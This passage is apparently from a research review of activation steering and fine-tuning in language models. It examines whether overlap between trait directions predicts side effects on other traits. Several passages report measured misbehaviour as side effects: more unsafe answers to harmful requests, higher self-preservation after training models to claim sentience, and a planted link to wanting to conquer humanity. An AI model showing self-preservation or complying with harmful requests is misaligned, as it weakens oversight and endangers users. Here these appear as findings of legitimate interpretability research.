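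## Steering experiments that compare overlap with spillover

Researchers have tested the plain cosine far more directly than scores based on shared latents. The largest tests come from three studies by Austin Kozlowski of the University of Chicago and co-authors, who steered models along one scale of meaning and measured the effect on others. These scales, called semantic axes, run between opposites such as kind and cruel or soft and hard. To find an axis's direction, the researchers took about ten pairs of antonyms, subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair, and averaged the differences. The result resembles a trait direction, but it captures how the model represents words rather than how it behaves.

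### Moving a word's embedding

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline studied 28 axes in the token embeddings of three Gemma 3 models. In the 12-billion-parameter model, many pairs of axes had cosines below 0.05, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3.

These overlaps follow human associations fairly closely. In a survey of 1,750 Americans, each word received about 24 ratings on each scale, and the correlation between two scales' ratings measured how strongly people associate them. Across pairs of scales, these survey correlations and the model's cosines correlated at 0.76.

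To test for spillover, the researchers moved a word's embedding along one axis by 35% of the embedding's length, restored the original length, and asked the model about a different axis. For example, they moved "winter" toward *beautiful* and asked whether the model associated winter more with "kind" or "cruel". They measured the probability of "kind" as a share of the combined probability of both words, and averaged this share over ten antonym pairs and both orders of presenting them.

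Spillover rose roughly in proportion to the cosine in all three models. In the smallest (1 billion parameters), steering along one axis shifted answers on the most closely aligned axes by about 10 percentage points. The effects were smaller in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models but still clearly related to overlap. Llama and Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters showed a similar but somewhat weaker pattern.

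The researchers also tried to remove the overlap by whitening the embedding space, which makes many axes overlap less. Before whitening, words' positions on an axis correlated with human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the axis. Whitening lowered the average correlation by about 20%, so the positions explained roughly a third less of the variance in the ratings. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline conclude that the overlap reflects real relations between meanings.

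That result concerns human ratings, however. Axes could come to match human associations less closely even as their cosines predicted side effects better. In the two Gemma models that Ong and colleagues studied, whitening made cosines much better predictors of spillover between assistant behaviours.

### Steering only the rated word

Kozlowski and Boutyline repeated the test with 32 axes in the residual stream, where most steering takes place. They used layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B, along with two Qwen3 models.

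The researchers steered only the tokens of the word under discussion, such as "piano", in the two places where the prompt mentions it. Steering toward *beautiful* at the position where the model chooses its answer might make every pleasant word more likely, whatever the question. Steering only "piano" rules out this trivial kind of spillover, because it can change the answer only through later tokens that attend to that word.

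The axes overlapped considerably. The first three principal components explained more than 45% of their variance in the 3B model and more than 33% in the 70B model, compared with 9.4% for 32 orthogonal axes. If the axes are equally long, those shares imply a root-mean-square cosine between axes of at least 0.22 in the 3B model and 0.15 in the 70B model, both more than ten times the value for random directions.

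Cosines predicted both the direction and the size of spillover. Spillover was much smaller in the 70B model, but steering also changed the intended axis only about a tenth as much. Kozlowski and Boutyline therefore attribute the difference to resistance to steering in general, not to larger models keeping their concepts more separate. One possible reason for the resistance is that attention layers before layer 40 have already copied much of the information about "piano" to later tokens, which the steering does not reach. Dividing each spillover by the intended effect would give a fairer comparison between models.

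The choice of scale also affected the results. In Qwen3 1.7B, many pairs of axes seemed to have no spillover when it was measured as a change in probability, because the model's answer probabilities were already close to 0 or 1. Doubling a probability of 0.01, for example, adds only one percentage point. When the researchers measured the change in logits instead, the cluster of apparent zeros disappeared.

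Even so, a correlation between cosine and spillover across pairs of axes could have another explanation. A model trained on text in which beautiful things tend to be kind could learn that association and answer accordingly, even if the angle between the two axes played no role. The two measures would then be correlated because both come from the same text. One way to test this is to change the angles within a single model and see whether the spillovers change with them.

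### One model, two political personas

In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) used a one-sentence system prompt to instruct Llama 3.1 8B to respond as an American liberal Democrat or as an American conservative Republican. They extracted 33 axes separately under each persona at layer 24, and used a helpful-assistant prompt and an empty prompt as baselines.

The personas changed how the axes aligned with each other. The cosine between the liberal–conservative and good–bad axes was 0.39 under the liberal persona, −0.47 under the conservative persona, and close to zero with no system prompt. Less obviously political relations changed too. Under the conservative persona, *hard* was more closely aligned with *strong* (0.55, compared with 0.26 under the liberal persona) and with *good*.

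These changes were similar across eight models. When the researchers subtracted each model's conservative cosines from its liberal ones, the differences correlated at 0.84 on average between models. They also trained small word2vec models on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails, with 69 million tokens per side. The differences between the liberal and conservative word2vec models correlated at 0.64 on average with the differences that the personas produced.

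They pushed the activation at the prompt's last token along one axis, by a third of the activation's length, and asked the model to choose between the two ends of another axis. They averaged the change in log-odds over 1,000 common words. With 33 axes, there are 33 × 32 = 1,056 combinations of a steered axis and a different measured axis. They then correlated each persona's spillovers with cosines from three sources. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained.

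| Source of the cosines | Correlation with liberal spillovers | Variance explained | Correlation with conservative spillovers | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same persona | 0.59 | 35% | 0.74 | 55% |
| Helpful assistant | 0.54 | 29% | 0.64 | 41% |
| The opposite persona | 0.44 | 19% | 0.57 | 32% |

The cosines between each persona's own trait directions predicted its spillovers best. For all 1,056 combinations, the researchers also subtracted one persona's cosine and spillover from the other's. The differences in cosine correlated with the differences in spillover at 0.69, explaining 48% of their variance.

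The correlation between differences is the hardest of these findings to explain without overlap. Subtracting the results for one persona from those for the other cancels any influence that is the same under both. Such influences could produce a correlation in a single condition. For example, some axes might respond to every push because the model is uncertain about them, and some answer words might be easier to promote than others. The weights, the rated words, the antonyms and the relative size of the push were also identical under both personas. Any other explanation would need something else that the system prompt changes in nearly the same pattern as the cosines.

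One possibility is that the persona changes the model's associations, which then alter the angles and the answers separately. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that overlap predicts spillover than that overlap causes it. The liberal–conservative axis also changed far more than any other, so the 64 of 1,056 combinations that include it could contribute a lot to the correlation. Repeating the calculation without them would show how much they matter.

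Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee steered at the last token, which directly produces the answer, so they left out each axis's effect on its own rating. But a vector for another axis that overlaps with good–bad could also directly promote the word "good". Steering only the rated word under each persona would show how much of the 0.69 depends on this direct effect.

Developers can use cosines from the default assistant to help predict spillover when the model is playing another role, but in the table these cosines explain less of the spillover than cosines extracted in that role.

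### Nervousness and carelessness

Tests on character traits are much smaller. When Feng and colleagues steered toward "nervous" at the highest strength, carelessness rose only 18% as much as nervousness, although the cosine between the two traits' directions is 0.601.

Much of that gap depends on the scale, because the careless score started at 2.8 out of 100, where a judge's scale tends to compress changes. The last two columns of the table show the change in carelessness as a fraction of the change in nervousness, first in points and then after converting the published averages to log-odds.

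| Steering strength | Nervous score | Careless score | Ratio in points | Ratio in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 13.0 | 2.8 | | |
| 1 | 45.6 | 10.5 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 96.8 | 18.2 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

In log-odds, some ratios are above the cosine and others are below it. This doesn't confirm the cosine rule, because a judge's score is not a probability and the ratio varies by a factor of two. The result also depends on which effects are compared. At strength 1, the "careless" direction raised carelessness by 5.2 in log-odds and the "nervous" direction raised it by 1.4, or 27% as much. If the two vectors are equally long, a cosine of 0.601 predicts 60%. The safest reading is that the cosine predicted the correct sign for this pair, but its error in size could be small or large, depending on the scale.

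Feng and colleagues also added the directions for "inventive" and "nervous" together. At strength 1, "inventive" alone raised carelessness by 0.7 points and "nervous" alone raised it by 7.7. The combination raised it by 8.4, exactly the sum. The researchers describe "inventive" as nearly orthogonal to both nervousness and carelessness, so overlap would also predict its small effect on carelessness.

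In another test, the researchers held "outgoing" at strength 1 and varied "compassionate". Each unit of "compassionate" changed the agreeableness score by about 5.3 points and the extraversion score by 0.6, a ratio of nearly nine to one that held across five layers. They regard this as evidence of causal independence. However, the constant push toward "outgoing" had already raised extraversion to about 80 to 85 out of 100, which left less room for a side effect to appear.

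### What the correlations measure

The Kozlowski studies keep the signs of both cosines and spillovers. A signed correlation shows whether traits whose directions point the same way tend to rise together. Predicting which traits will change most, whether up or down, requires the correlation between absolute values, and the two correlations can be completely different.

Suppose that four pairs of traits have cosines of 0.2, 0.4, −0.2 and −0.4, and that their spillovers are 8, 6, −8 and −6 points. The signed correlation is 0.89, because each spillover has the same sign as its cosine. The correlation between absolute values is −1, because the pairs with less overlap have the larger spillovers. A developer who tested the most overlapping traits first would start with those that change least. The absolute correlation can also be high while the signed correlation is low, if overlap predicts which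 traits will change but not whether they will rise or fall.

Signed correlations also depend on which end of each axis counts as positive. Reversing soft–hard changes the sign of every cosine between it and another axis, and of every spillover between them. The products of cosines and spillovers stay the same, but their averages change, and the usual correlation subtracts those averages. A version without the subtraction avoids the problem:

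r₀ = Σ cᵢⱼsᵢⱼ / √(Σ cᵢⱼ² · Σ sᵢⱼ²)

Here cᵢⱼ is the cosine between axes i and j, and sᵢⱼ is the spillover from i to j. This correction is less necessary for traits with a natural positive end, such as honesty, than for scales like soft–hard.

The number of pairs makes the evidence look more precise than it is. The 1,056 combinations in the persona study contain only 528 different cosines, all computed from 33 axes. A poor estimate of one axis affects all 64 combinations that include it. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.59 would run from 0.55 to 0.63 with 1,056 independent observations, and from 0.31 to 0.78 with 33. The right width is probably somewhere between the two. The same concern applies to the p < 0.001 that Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline report for their 28 axes, if they calculated it as though every pair were independent.

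A Mantel test handles this better. It shuffles the names of the axes in one of the two tables, moving rows and columns together, and recalculates the correlation thousands of times. The real correlation counts as significant only if few of the shuffled tables match it. Researchers can also leave out one axis at a time to see whether any single axis accounts for the result. The comparison between a persona's own geometry and the opposite one is less vulnerable than it appears from the separate intervals, because both correlations use the same spillovers and so share much of their error.

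A high correlation also leaves the size of the effect open. If every spillover were a tenth as large, the correlation would stay the same. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tests size more directly. It compares 14 directions for the same behaviour, in a series that includes a probe, which is a classifier trained to detect the behaviour, and the difference in means. Every direction could push only until it caused a fixed amount of side effects. The forecast for each direction w, relative to the difference in means, was

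(strength allowed for w / strength allowed for the difference in means) × cosine between the two

This forecast needs only one measurement of the steering effect, for the difference in means. Across the 14 directions, its correlation with the measured effects was between 0.91 and 1.00 in all six cases. It also matched the sizes of the effects for truthfulness in the Llama and Qwen models. In Gemma, the forecasts were too low throughout. The paper attributes this to a large component of Gemma's difference in means that neither detects nor steers the behaviour, which lowers the cosine between the difference in means and every other direction. Such a component could distort the cosine between two different traits in the same way. Forecasting across traits is also harder than forecasting in this experiment, where all the directions concern one behaviour.

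### From word ratings to behaviour

Choosing between "soft" and "hard" for a piano is very different from giving advice or using tools. The forced choice ends once the model picks one of the two words. In a conversation, steering usually acts on every token the model generates, each sentence influences the next, and the model can express a trait in many ways or not at all.

The evidence that overlap predicts spillover is weaker when researchers score written answers. In Ong and colleagues' study of 67 assistant behaviours, even the best version of the cosine predicted less than a quarter of the variance in spillover, compared with 35% and 55% in the word-rating experiment with personas. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because Ong's group predicted behaviours left out of the fit, which is a harder test.

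Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, steered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct toward one of four values (accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, or obligations to the future) while it answered questions about climate change. A judge compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and decided which emphasized a given value more, so picking the steered answer 50% of the time means no effect. The four directions overlapped strongly, with cosines from 0.54 to 0.87.

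On 200 questions, steering won 55.2% of comparisons on the intended value and 49.4% on the other three. The average cosine was 0.69, so the cosine rule predicts about 53.6% for the other three. In a 20-question trial at the same strength, steering won 68.1% on the intended value and 63.7% on the others. Measured from 50%, the side effect in that trial was about three-quarters as large as the intended effect, close to what the cosines imply. The larger run deserves more weight, but its intended effect was only about five points, so there would be little spillover to detect.

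The same study suggests why directions can overlap without a matching side effect. Pan and colleagues built each direction by comparing the model's activations under a persona that stresses one value with its activations under a neutral prompt. Across the four values, persona prompts alone on average raised the model's emphasis on the intended value by 2.2 points out of 10 and lowered its emphasis on the other values by 0.3. Yet all six cosines between the directions are positive. Pan and colleagues attribute the overlap to a general tendency to be opinionated, which any of the personas would bring out. That tendency need not increase the emphasis on other values, since an opinionated answer about costs may not mention justice.

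Traits with overlapping directions can also have opposite effects on a third behaviour. Feng and colleagues gave their steered models harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test of safety training. Without steering, 25.3% of the requests got an unsafe answer. Steering toward "careless" raised this to 29.1%, while steering toward "nervous" lowered it to 21.1%, even though the two directions have a cosine of 0.601. A developer relying on that overlap would have expected more unsafe answers from the nervous model, although differences of about four points may be partly noise.

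The cosine fails most on agent tasks, in which a model uses tools to get something done. In Yap's study, the directions for persistence and risk calibration changed their own traits by 0.52 and 0.40 standard deviations but changed autonomy by 1.29. The directions overlap so little that the cosine rule would have predicted a change in autonomy of less than 0.05. However, cosines between directions from different layers are a poor test of the rule.

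A single autonomy score also misses differences in how the model behaved. Without steering, 78% of the model's tool calls were questions to the user. Steering with the autonomy direction cut this to 5% and raised the share of calls that ran code from zero to 48%. Steering with the tool-use direction cut questions to 6%, but 88% of calls were then web searches. A developer who measured only autonomy would have recorded similar spillover from the two edits, even though they made the agent do quite different things.

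## Experiments that remove the overlap

A correlation between overlap and spillover does not show that one causes the other. A more direct test is to change the trait directions until they no longer overlap and then steer with the new ones. If overlap causes spillover, the spillover should stop.

### Steering the Big Five with orthogonal directions

In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari and colleagues ran this test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. They extracted one direction per Big Five trait, averaged it across layers, and steered with the original directions (condition C0) and with five altered sets. In the table, D is the matrix whose rows are the unit-length directions, and its Gram matrix G = DDᵀ contains the cosines between all pairs. The last two columns describe the Llama directions.

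| Condition | Method | Largest remaining cosine, ignoring sign | Trait signal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, soft symmetric whitening | ((1 − γ)G + γI)^(−1/2) D, with γ between 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| C2, Gram–Schmidt | Take the directions in order and subtract from each its projection onto the earlier ones | 0 | −1.00 to 0.63 |
| C3, selective orthogonalisation | Subtract the projection only for pairs with a cosine beyond 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.63 to 1.00 |
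| C4, soft projection | Subtract half the projection for those pairs | 0.53 | 0.85 to 1.00 |
| C5, hard symmetric orthonormalisation | G^(−1/2) D | 0 | 0.83 to 0.94 |

The researchers steered each trait up and down with equal strength while the model answered interview questions based on a personality inventory. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 to 5. The next table gives the difference in rating between steering up and steering down, first for the target trait and then for the other trait that changed most.

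| Steered trait | Llama, C0 | Llama, C5 | Ministral, C0 | Ministral, C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1; neuroticism −3.5 | 2.9; neuroticism −3.0 | 3.3; agreeableness 3.3 | 3.1; agreeableness 2.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9; neuroticism −2.9 | 2.9; agreeableness 2.6 | 2.2; neuroticism −2.0 | 2.4; agreeableness 2.0 |
| Extraversion | 3.0; neuroticism −3.1 | 3.0; neuroticism −2.5 | 3.1; agreeableness 3.3 | 3.3; agreeableness 3.0 |
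| Agreeableness | 3.3; conscientiousness 2.8 | 3.7; neuroticism −3.1 | 2.7; neuroticism −3.3 | 2.8; neuroticism −2.3 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1; agreeableness −3.1 | 3.2; agreeableness −3.1 | 0.7; extraversion −1.2 | 0.1; extraversion −1.1 |

Hard orthonormalisation reduced the side effects only slightly. The largest side effect fell from an average of 3.1 points to 2.9 in Llama, and from 2.6 to 2.2 in Ministral. The intended effects hardly changed on average. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that removing the overlap between directions does not guarantee that the traits behave independently.

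The small reductions are probably not just noise. The formula for C1 should leave some overlap, but the C1 directions had none, so C1 and C5 were in effect two runs with nearly the same directions. In Llama, each of the 25 effects differed between the two runs by at most 0.25 points, which is half the change in openness's effect on neuroticism.

Fluency fell more clearly. Scores for text steered toward and away from openness dropped from 5.0 and 3.8 to about 4.4 and 2.8 under C3 to C5. For extraversion, they dropped from 4.9 and 4.3 to 3.8 and 3.6. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that orthogonalisation removes shared components that the model needs for fluent text. But the baseline scores come from the group's 2025 paper, where steering moved openness by 1.2 points, compared with 3.1 in these experiments, so stronger steering may explain part of the loss. Fluency for openness was also no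 better under C3 and C4, which left cosines of about 0.5, than under C5. It's not certain that the scores measure fluency, because the fluency prompt printed in the 2025 paper is for rating how strongly an answer reflects a personality trait.

### Overlap with the original directions

Orthogonalisation makes the new trait directions orthogonal to each other. But when researchers steer trait A, the cosine rule predicts spillover to trait B from the angle between the vector they add and B's original direction, which stands in for B's read-out direction. Replacing B's steering vector does not change how the model produces B.

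Suppose two directions have a cosine of 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. Symmetric orthonormalisation turns each of them outward by 15 degrees, so the new pair is 90 degrees apart. But each new direction is only 75 degrees from the other trait's original, which is a cosine of 0.26. For an original cosine c, the remaining one is

(√(1 + c) − √(1 − c)) / 2

so about half of the overlap survives. Gram–Schmidt leaves whichever direction comes first unchanged, with all of its overlap. To remove the overlap with every other original direction, researchers need the dual vectors, the rows of G⁻¹D. They work because G⁻¹DDᵀ is the identity matrix, which means that each dual vector has a dot product of 1 with its own original and 0 with all the others.

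| Method | Cosine between new A and new B | New A with original B | New B with original A | New A with original A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Gram–Schmidt, A first | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Symmetric orthonormalisation | 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| Dual vectors | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.87 |

The dual vectors are not orthogonal to each other, so they would fail the usual check that the overlap is gone.

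The same calculation is possible for the Big Five, using the cosines that Bhandari's group published in 2025. The directions in the later paper may differ somewhat, so the cosines below are approximate. The effects were measured in Llama.

| Steered trait | Cosine with the original neuroticism direction, before and after C5 | Effect on neuroticism, before and after C5 |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.48, −0.19 | −3.5, −3.0 |
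| Extraversion | −0.46, −0.21 | −3.1, −2.5 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.41, −0.19 | −2.9, −2.0 |
| Agreeableness | −0.55, −0.26 | −2.8 or weaker, −3.1 |

Symmetric orthonormalisation therefore removed a little over half of the relevant overlap. Spillover from three of the traits fell by 14% to 31%, while spillover from agreeableness rose. These results count against the cosine rule, which predicts a much larger reduction. They do not show that spillover persists at zero overlap, because some of the relevant overlap remained.

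The Gram–Schmidt results give more support to the idea that overlap causes spillover. Two of the Llama directions were reversed: steering "toward" conscientiousness or extraversion lowered the trait by about three points. The researchers say the order of the subtractions destroyed the traits' meaning, but a retained signal of −1.00 more likely means that the software flipped the sign, as common routines for this calculation often do. Apart from the sign, the intended effects were as large as under C5, but the average side effect was 1.6 points instead of 2.2. The conscientiousness direction hardly affected openness, agreeableness or neuroticism, although it still moved extraversion by 2.3 points. Gram–Schmidt should produce this mixture, since traits late in the order lose more of their overlap with the originals. In Ministral, however, the average side effect was almost the same under C2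 (1.6 points) as under C5 (1.7).

It is also somewhat unclear how much the directions overlapped during steering. The layer-averaged directions may be orthogonal but differ from the directions at the layer where steering takes place. The steering procedure also projects each direction onto a shared set of leading axes. If there are fewer than five axes, five directions can't all remain orthogonal after the projection.

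### Other attempts at orthogonal steering

Bhandari and colleagues (2025) found that strict orthogonality substantially weakened steering, so they orthogonalised only pairs of traits with a cosine above 0.5. They argue that some traits share meaning, and that removing the shared part pushes the directions outside the model's natural range of activations. Their example is agreeableness and openness, for which orthogonalisation made the results much worse. But the cosine between those two directions is only 0.373, so removing the overlap from one would leave 93% of its length. The projection onto a few shared axes may have caused more of the damage. Either way, a weaker edit usually has weaker side effects too, so a fall in spillover is meaningful only relative to the intended effect.

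*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* reports that Gram–Schmidt removed the geometric overlap but had a negligible effect on behaviour. The Big Five and Myers-Briggs directions had little overlap to remove. Two directions with a cosine of 0.1 become orthogonal if one is turned by about six degrees, which would not be expected to change behaviour much. Venkatesh and Kurapath found that even larger changes to a steering vector can leave its effect almost the same. A negligible effect would be stronger evidence in the study's ad hoc traits, which overlapped more, especially if the test included the traits that Gram–Schmidt changed most.

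Orthogonal directions appear much more useful in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues, 2026). Its method, Sequential Adaptive Steering, trains one classifier per trait and uses the classifier's weights as the steering direction. Each new classifier trains on a mix of ordinary activations and activations that the earlier directions have shifted by random amounts. Because the shifts carry no information about the new trait, the classifier learns to ignore them, and the new direction ends up nearly orthogonal to the earlier ones.

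Hoppe and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct toward high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness at once. GPT-4 scored the steered model's answers to a 44-item inventory from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and lower values usually mean more coherent text.

| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
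| Independently trained directions | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Sequential Adaptive Steering | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

The sequential method moved each trait three to six times as far as independent training did, with much less loss of coherence. This is good evidence that preparing each direction for the edits that come before it helps. But all three traits in the table were targets, so the numbers do not measure spillover from steering one trait. The sequential method also changes more than the angles between directions. To isolate the effect of the angles, Hoppe and colleagues could have orthogonalised the independently trained directions and tested those as well.

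Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, tried to make a model less sycophantic without making it less warm. Steering against sycophancy alone lowered the sycophancy score from 85.0% to 46.0% and the warmth score from 61.5% to 26.5%. Adding steering toward warmth raised sycophancy to 51.5% and warmth to 30.0%. When the researchers first converted the activations to coordinates in which the two directions are orthogonal, warmth reached 42.0% at the same level of sycophancy.

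That improvement in the warmth score must come from using the two original vectors in different amounts, not from removing the overlap. According to the paper's formulas, changing the warmth coordinate and converting back adds a multiple of the original warmth direction, so the total push is still a sum of the two original vectors. The method may be a good way to choose steering strengths, but it does not test whether overlap causes spillover.

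### Tests with dual vectors

Pan and colleagues also tested dual vectors for the four strongly overlapping value directions in their climate-change study. As before, 50% means steering had no effect.

| Directions | Steered answer preferred on the intended value | On the other values |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 55.2% | 49.4% |
| Difference in means, dual vectors | 56.8% | 42.9% |
| First principal component | 53.3% | 49.6% |
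| First principal component, dual vectors | 57.5% | 49.5% |
| Classifier weights, no correction | 55.5% | 49.7% |

Pan and colleagues subtract the last column from the one before it and report an improvement from 5.9 to 14.0 points for the difference in means. But the original directions had almost no spillover to remove, and the dual vectors made the model emphasise the other values less than it did without steering. This might be useful if someone wants to emphasise one value at the expense of the rest, but it is a larger side effect than the original directions had.

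Under the linear approximation, this can happen because strong overlap makes the dual vector for one value contain negative amounts of the other values' directions. If the original direction for accuracy does not increase the emphasis on social justice, despite the overlap, then subtracting the social justice direction from it will reduce that emphasis. Dual vectors therefore cancel spillover only when the original directions are good substitutes for the read-out directions.

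The classifier directions were close to orthogonal without any correction, yet they had almost the same intended and unintended effects as the differences in means, which overlapped heavily. The amount of overlap therefore did not predict which set of directions would cause more spillover. Pan and colleagues also tried basing the correction on the measured effects of steering instead of on angles, but the estimates were too noisy to use.

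With two directions, subtracting from each its projection onto the original version of the other gives the dual vectors, up to a change in length. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) uses this method to separate giving up a correct answer because the user objects from correcting a wrong answer because the user supplies evidence. The directions for these two behaviors had cosines of around 0.6. The study tested 36 combinations of model, steering location and objective on a set of multiple-choice questions. It counted a combination as selective if the model did not yield to pressure more often and got better at using evidence, both when the evidence appeared as a note and when the user presented it as their own claim.

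Orthogonalisation raised the number of selective combinations from 5 to 10 out of 36. It rose in three models and fell in Llama-3.1-8B. The overall increase could easily be chance, and the improvements were small even in the best combinations. The best combination for Llama-3.2-3B reduced yielding by 4.4 percentage points and improved both uses of evidence by 1.3. If the overlap had been the main obstacle to separating the behaviours, removing it should have helped more.

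### Judges who mix up traits

Some spillover may come from the ratings instead of the model. In a halo effect, a rater's impression of one trait influences their rating of another. For example, a judge who assumes that the author of a curious, enthusiastic answer is also kind will give it a higher agreeableness score, even if the answer shows no kindness. Changing the angle between the two trait directions would not remove this spillover.

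The Big Five experiments by Bhandari's group are vulnerable to this problem. The judge seems to have rated all five traits on answers to questions about the steered trait. For example, the averages for openness are multiples of one tenth, and nearly all those for conscientiousness are multiples of one ninth, which matches the inventory's ten questions about openness and nine about conscientiousness. An answer about trying new painting styles offers little evidence about neuroticism, but the judge still had to rate neuroticism from it.

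The trait definitions also overlap. The prompt printed in the 2025 paper tells the judge to look for "positive affect" when rating extraversion and "negative affect" when rating neuroticism. A more cheerful tone would change both scores even if the judge followed the instructions perfectly.

Halo effects probably don't explain all of the spillover, because the text itself sometimes showed signs of a trait that wasn't being steered. When the researchers steered Llama away from conscientiousness and asked about an essay, its answer sounded disorganised, but it also included "I'll probably fail!" and a complaint that its brain hurt, which a careful human reader would call neurotic too. Researchers could measure how much of the spillover comes from the judge by asking separate questions for each trait and letting the judge mark an answer as providing no evidence.

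### Pushes that are too strong

If a side effect has already reached the end of the rating scale, removing part of what causes it may not change the score. A difference of −3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 means that Llama scored at least 4.5 for neuroticism when steered away from openness. The method in the 2025 paper also searched for the highest steering strength that kept the average fluency score above 3.5.

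A simple model shows roughly how much saturation matters. It assumes that the neuroticism score follows a logistic curve from 1 to 5 and starts in the middle. If the push that produces the original difference of −3.5 is reduced in proportion to the overlap, which fell from −0.48 to −0.19, the model predicts a difference of about −2.0. A linear model would predict −1.4. The measured difference was −3.0, so this kind of saturation can account for only part of the gap.

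*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) examines 50 behaviours and finds that trait expression first rises and then falls as steering gets stronger. Past the peak, reducing the overlap could increase spillover. Testing several strengths, including weak ones, would show whether this has happened.

Feng and colleagues did not orthogonalise their directions, yet steering toward nervousness had only a small side effect on carelessness. Bhandari's group orthonormalised theirs, and side effects were still often as large as the intended effects. Differences in steering strength, questions and judging may therefore affect measured spillover more than orthogonalisation does.

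### Links that do not depend on overlap

A model may also have learned that two behaviours belong together, so that later layers produce one whenever they detect the other. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such links in *Behavioral Couplings* by training Qwen3.5-9B on documents about fictional characters, each with two distinctive behaviours. One character, Quanquer, is an alien who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. The training alone did not make the model show either behaviour.

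Hahm and colleagues then extracted a direction for each behaviour and steered toward one of the two. They repeated the experiment after projecting the other behaviour's direction out of the steering vector. The table shows how often the model displayed the untargeted behaviour.

| Steered behaviour | Other behaviour | Original vector | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 60% | 70% |
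| Interest in quantum mechanics and computing | Wanting to conquer humanity | 90% | 80% |
| Explaining science like a rubber duck | Urging users to give up friendships | 70% | 60% |

Each percentage comes from only ten answers and is the highest across all the layers and steering strengths tested, so it exaggerates the typical effect. The differences between the last two columns are one answer each. But in the same model without the documents, steering never produced the other behaviour at any layer or strength, so strong steering alone probably did not cause the spillover. A halo effect is also unlikely, because the researchers used separate questions for each behaviour, and a model asked about its ultimate goal either says it wants to conquer the world or does not.

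This is the clearest evidence that spillover can persist after overlap is removed, since the projection made the steering vector orthogonal to the other behaviour's original direction. That extracted direction may have missed part of the read-out direction, or later layers may have rebuilt the link between the two behaviours. A developer who saw a cosine of zero would have expected no side effect, but the model displayed the other behaviour in at least six out of ten answers at the most effective setting.

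## Fine-tuning experiments and what predicts their spillover

Hahm and colleagues trained links between behaviours into a model, but they measured the resulting spillover by steering. Developers more often change a model's character by fine-tuning, which trains its weights further on examples. The training data, rather than a chosen vector, then determine how the activations move, and this movement need not follow the trait direction.

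Let δ_A be the average shift in a layer's activations after training on trait A. If the later layers stay roughly the same, the spillover to trait B is about

S(A → B) ≈ g_B · δ_A

In steering, δ_A equals αv_A. After fine-tuning, the cosine between v_A and v_B can predict spillover well only if training also moves the activations mostly along v_A. An unpublished draft, *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), compares the shifts from training and from prompting for 134 traits in Qwen3.5-4B. The shift from training on a trait had a cosine of 0.60 with the shift from prompting for the same trait, and 0.34 with the shift from prompting for a different one. Training therefore moves the model in roughly the expected direction, but much of the agreement is not specific to the trait.

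Researchers can also estimate the movement before training. The gradient of the training loss shows which change in the activations would make the training answers more likely. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, calculated the cosine between this change and the "evil" direction while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on evil answers. With neutral prompts added to the data, which hardly affected what the model learned, the cosine averaged only 0.0145. But when they forced this small component to be positive throughout training, the model became more evil, and when they forced it to be negative, the model became less evil. The same calculation with another trait's direction gives a forecast of spillover to that trait.

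### Twenty-four traits in three models

Hunter and colleagues carried out the broadest study of spillover from training. It covered 24 traits, including agreeableness, sycophancy, power-seeking and several ethical outlooks. They used Qwen3.5-9B, its base version, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

The experiments used up to four methods to raise each trait. Two leave the model's weights unchanged: a system prompt that asks for the trait, and in-context learning, in which eight example answers precede the question. The other two change the weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate 50 answers that show the trait. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and the GRPO algorithm reinforces those that a judge scores highly for the trait.

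Spillovers are measured in standard deviations of each trait's log-odds score. In a typical successful run, the average change in the other traits was 27% as large as the change in the target. Some harmless-looking targets had worrying side effects in all three models. Fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by an average of 0.84, and fine-tuning the models to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10.

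The table shows how well different forecasts ranked the spillovers from supervised fine-tuning.

| Forecast of the spillover from A to B | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for A on the same model | 0.58 |
| The average effect on B of fine-tuning for other traits (drift) | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for A on the same model | 0.42 |
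| The effect on B of fine-tuning on neutral answers | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in humans | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, using various theories | 0.21–0.35 |
| The model's own prediction | 0.23–0.25 |
| The spillover from B to A | 0.18 |

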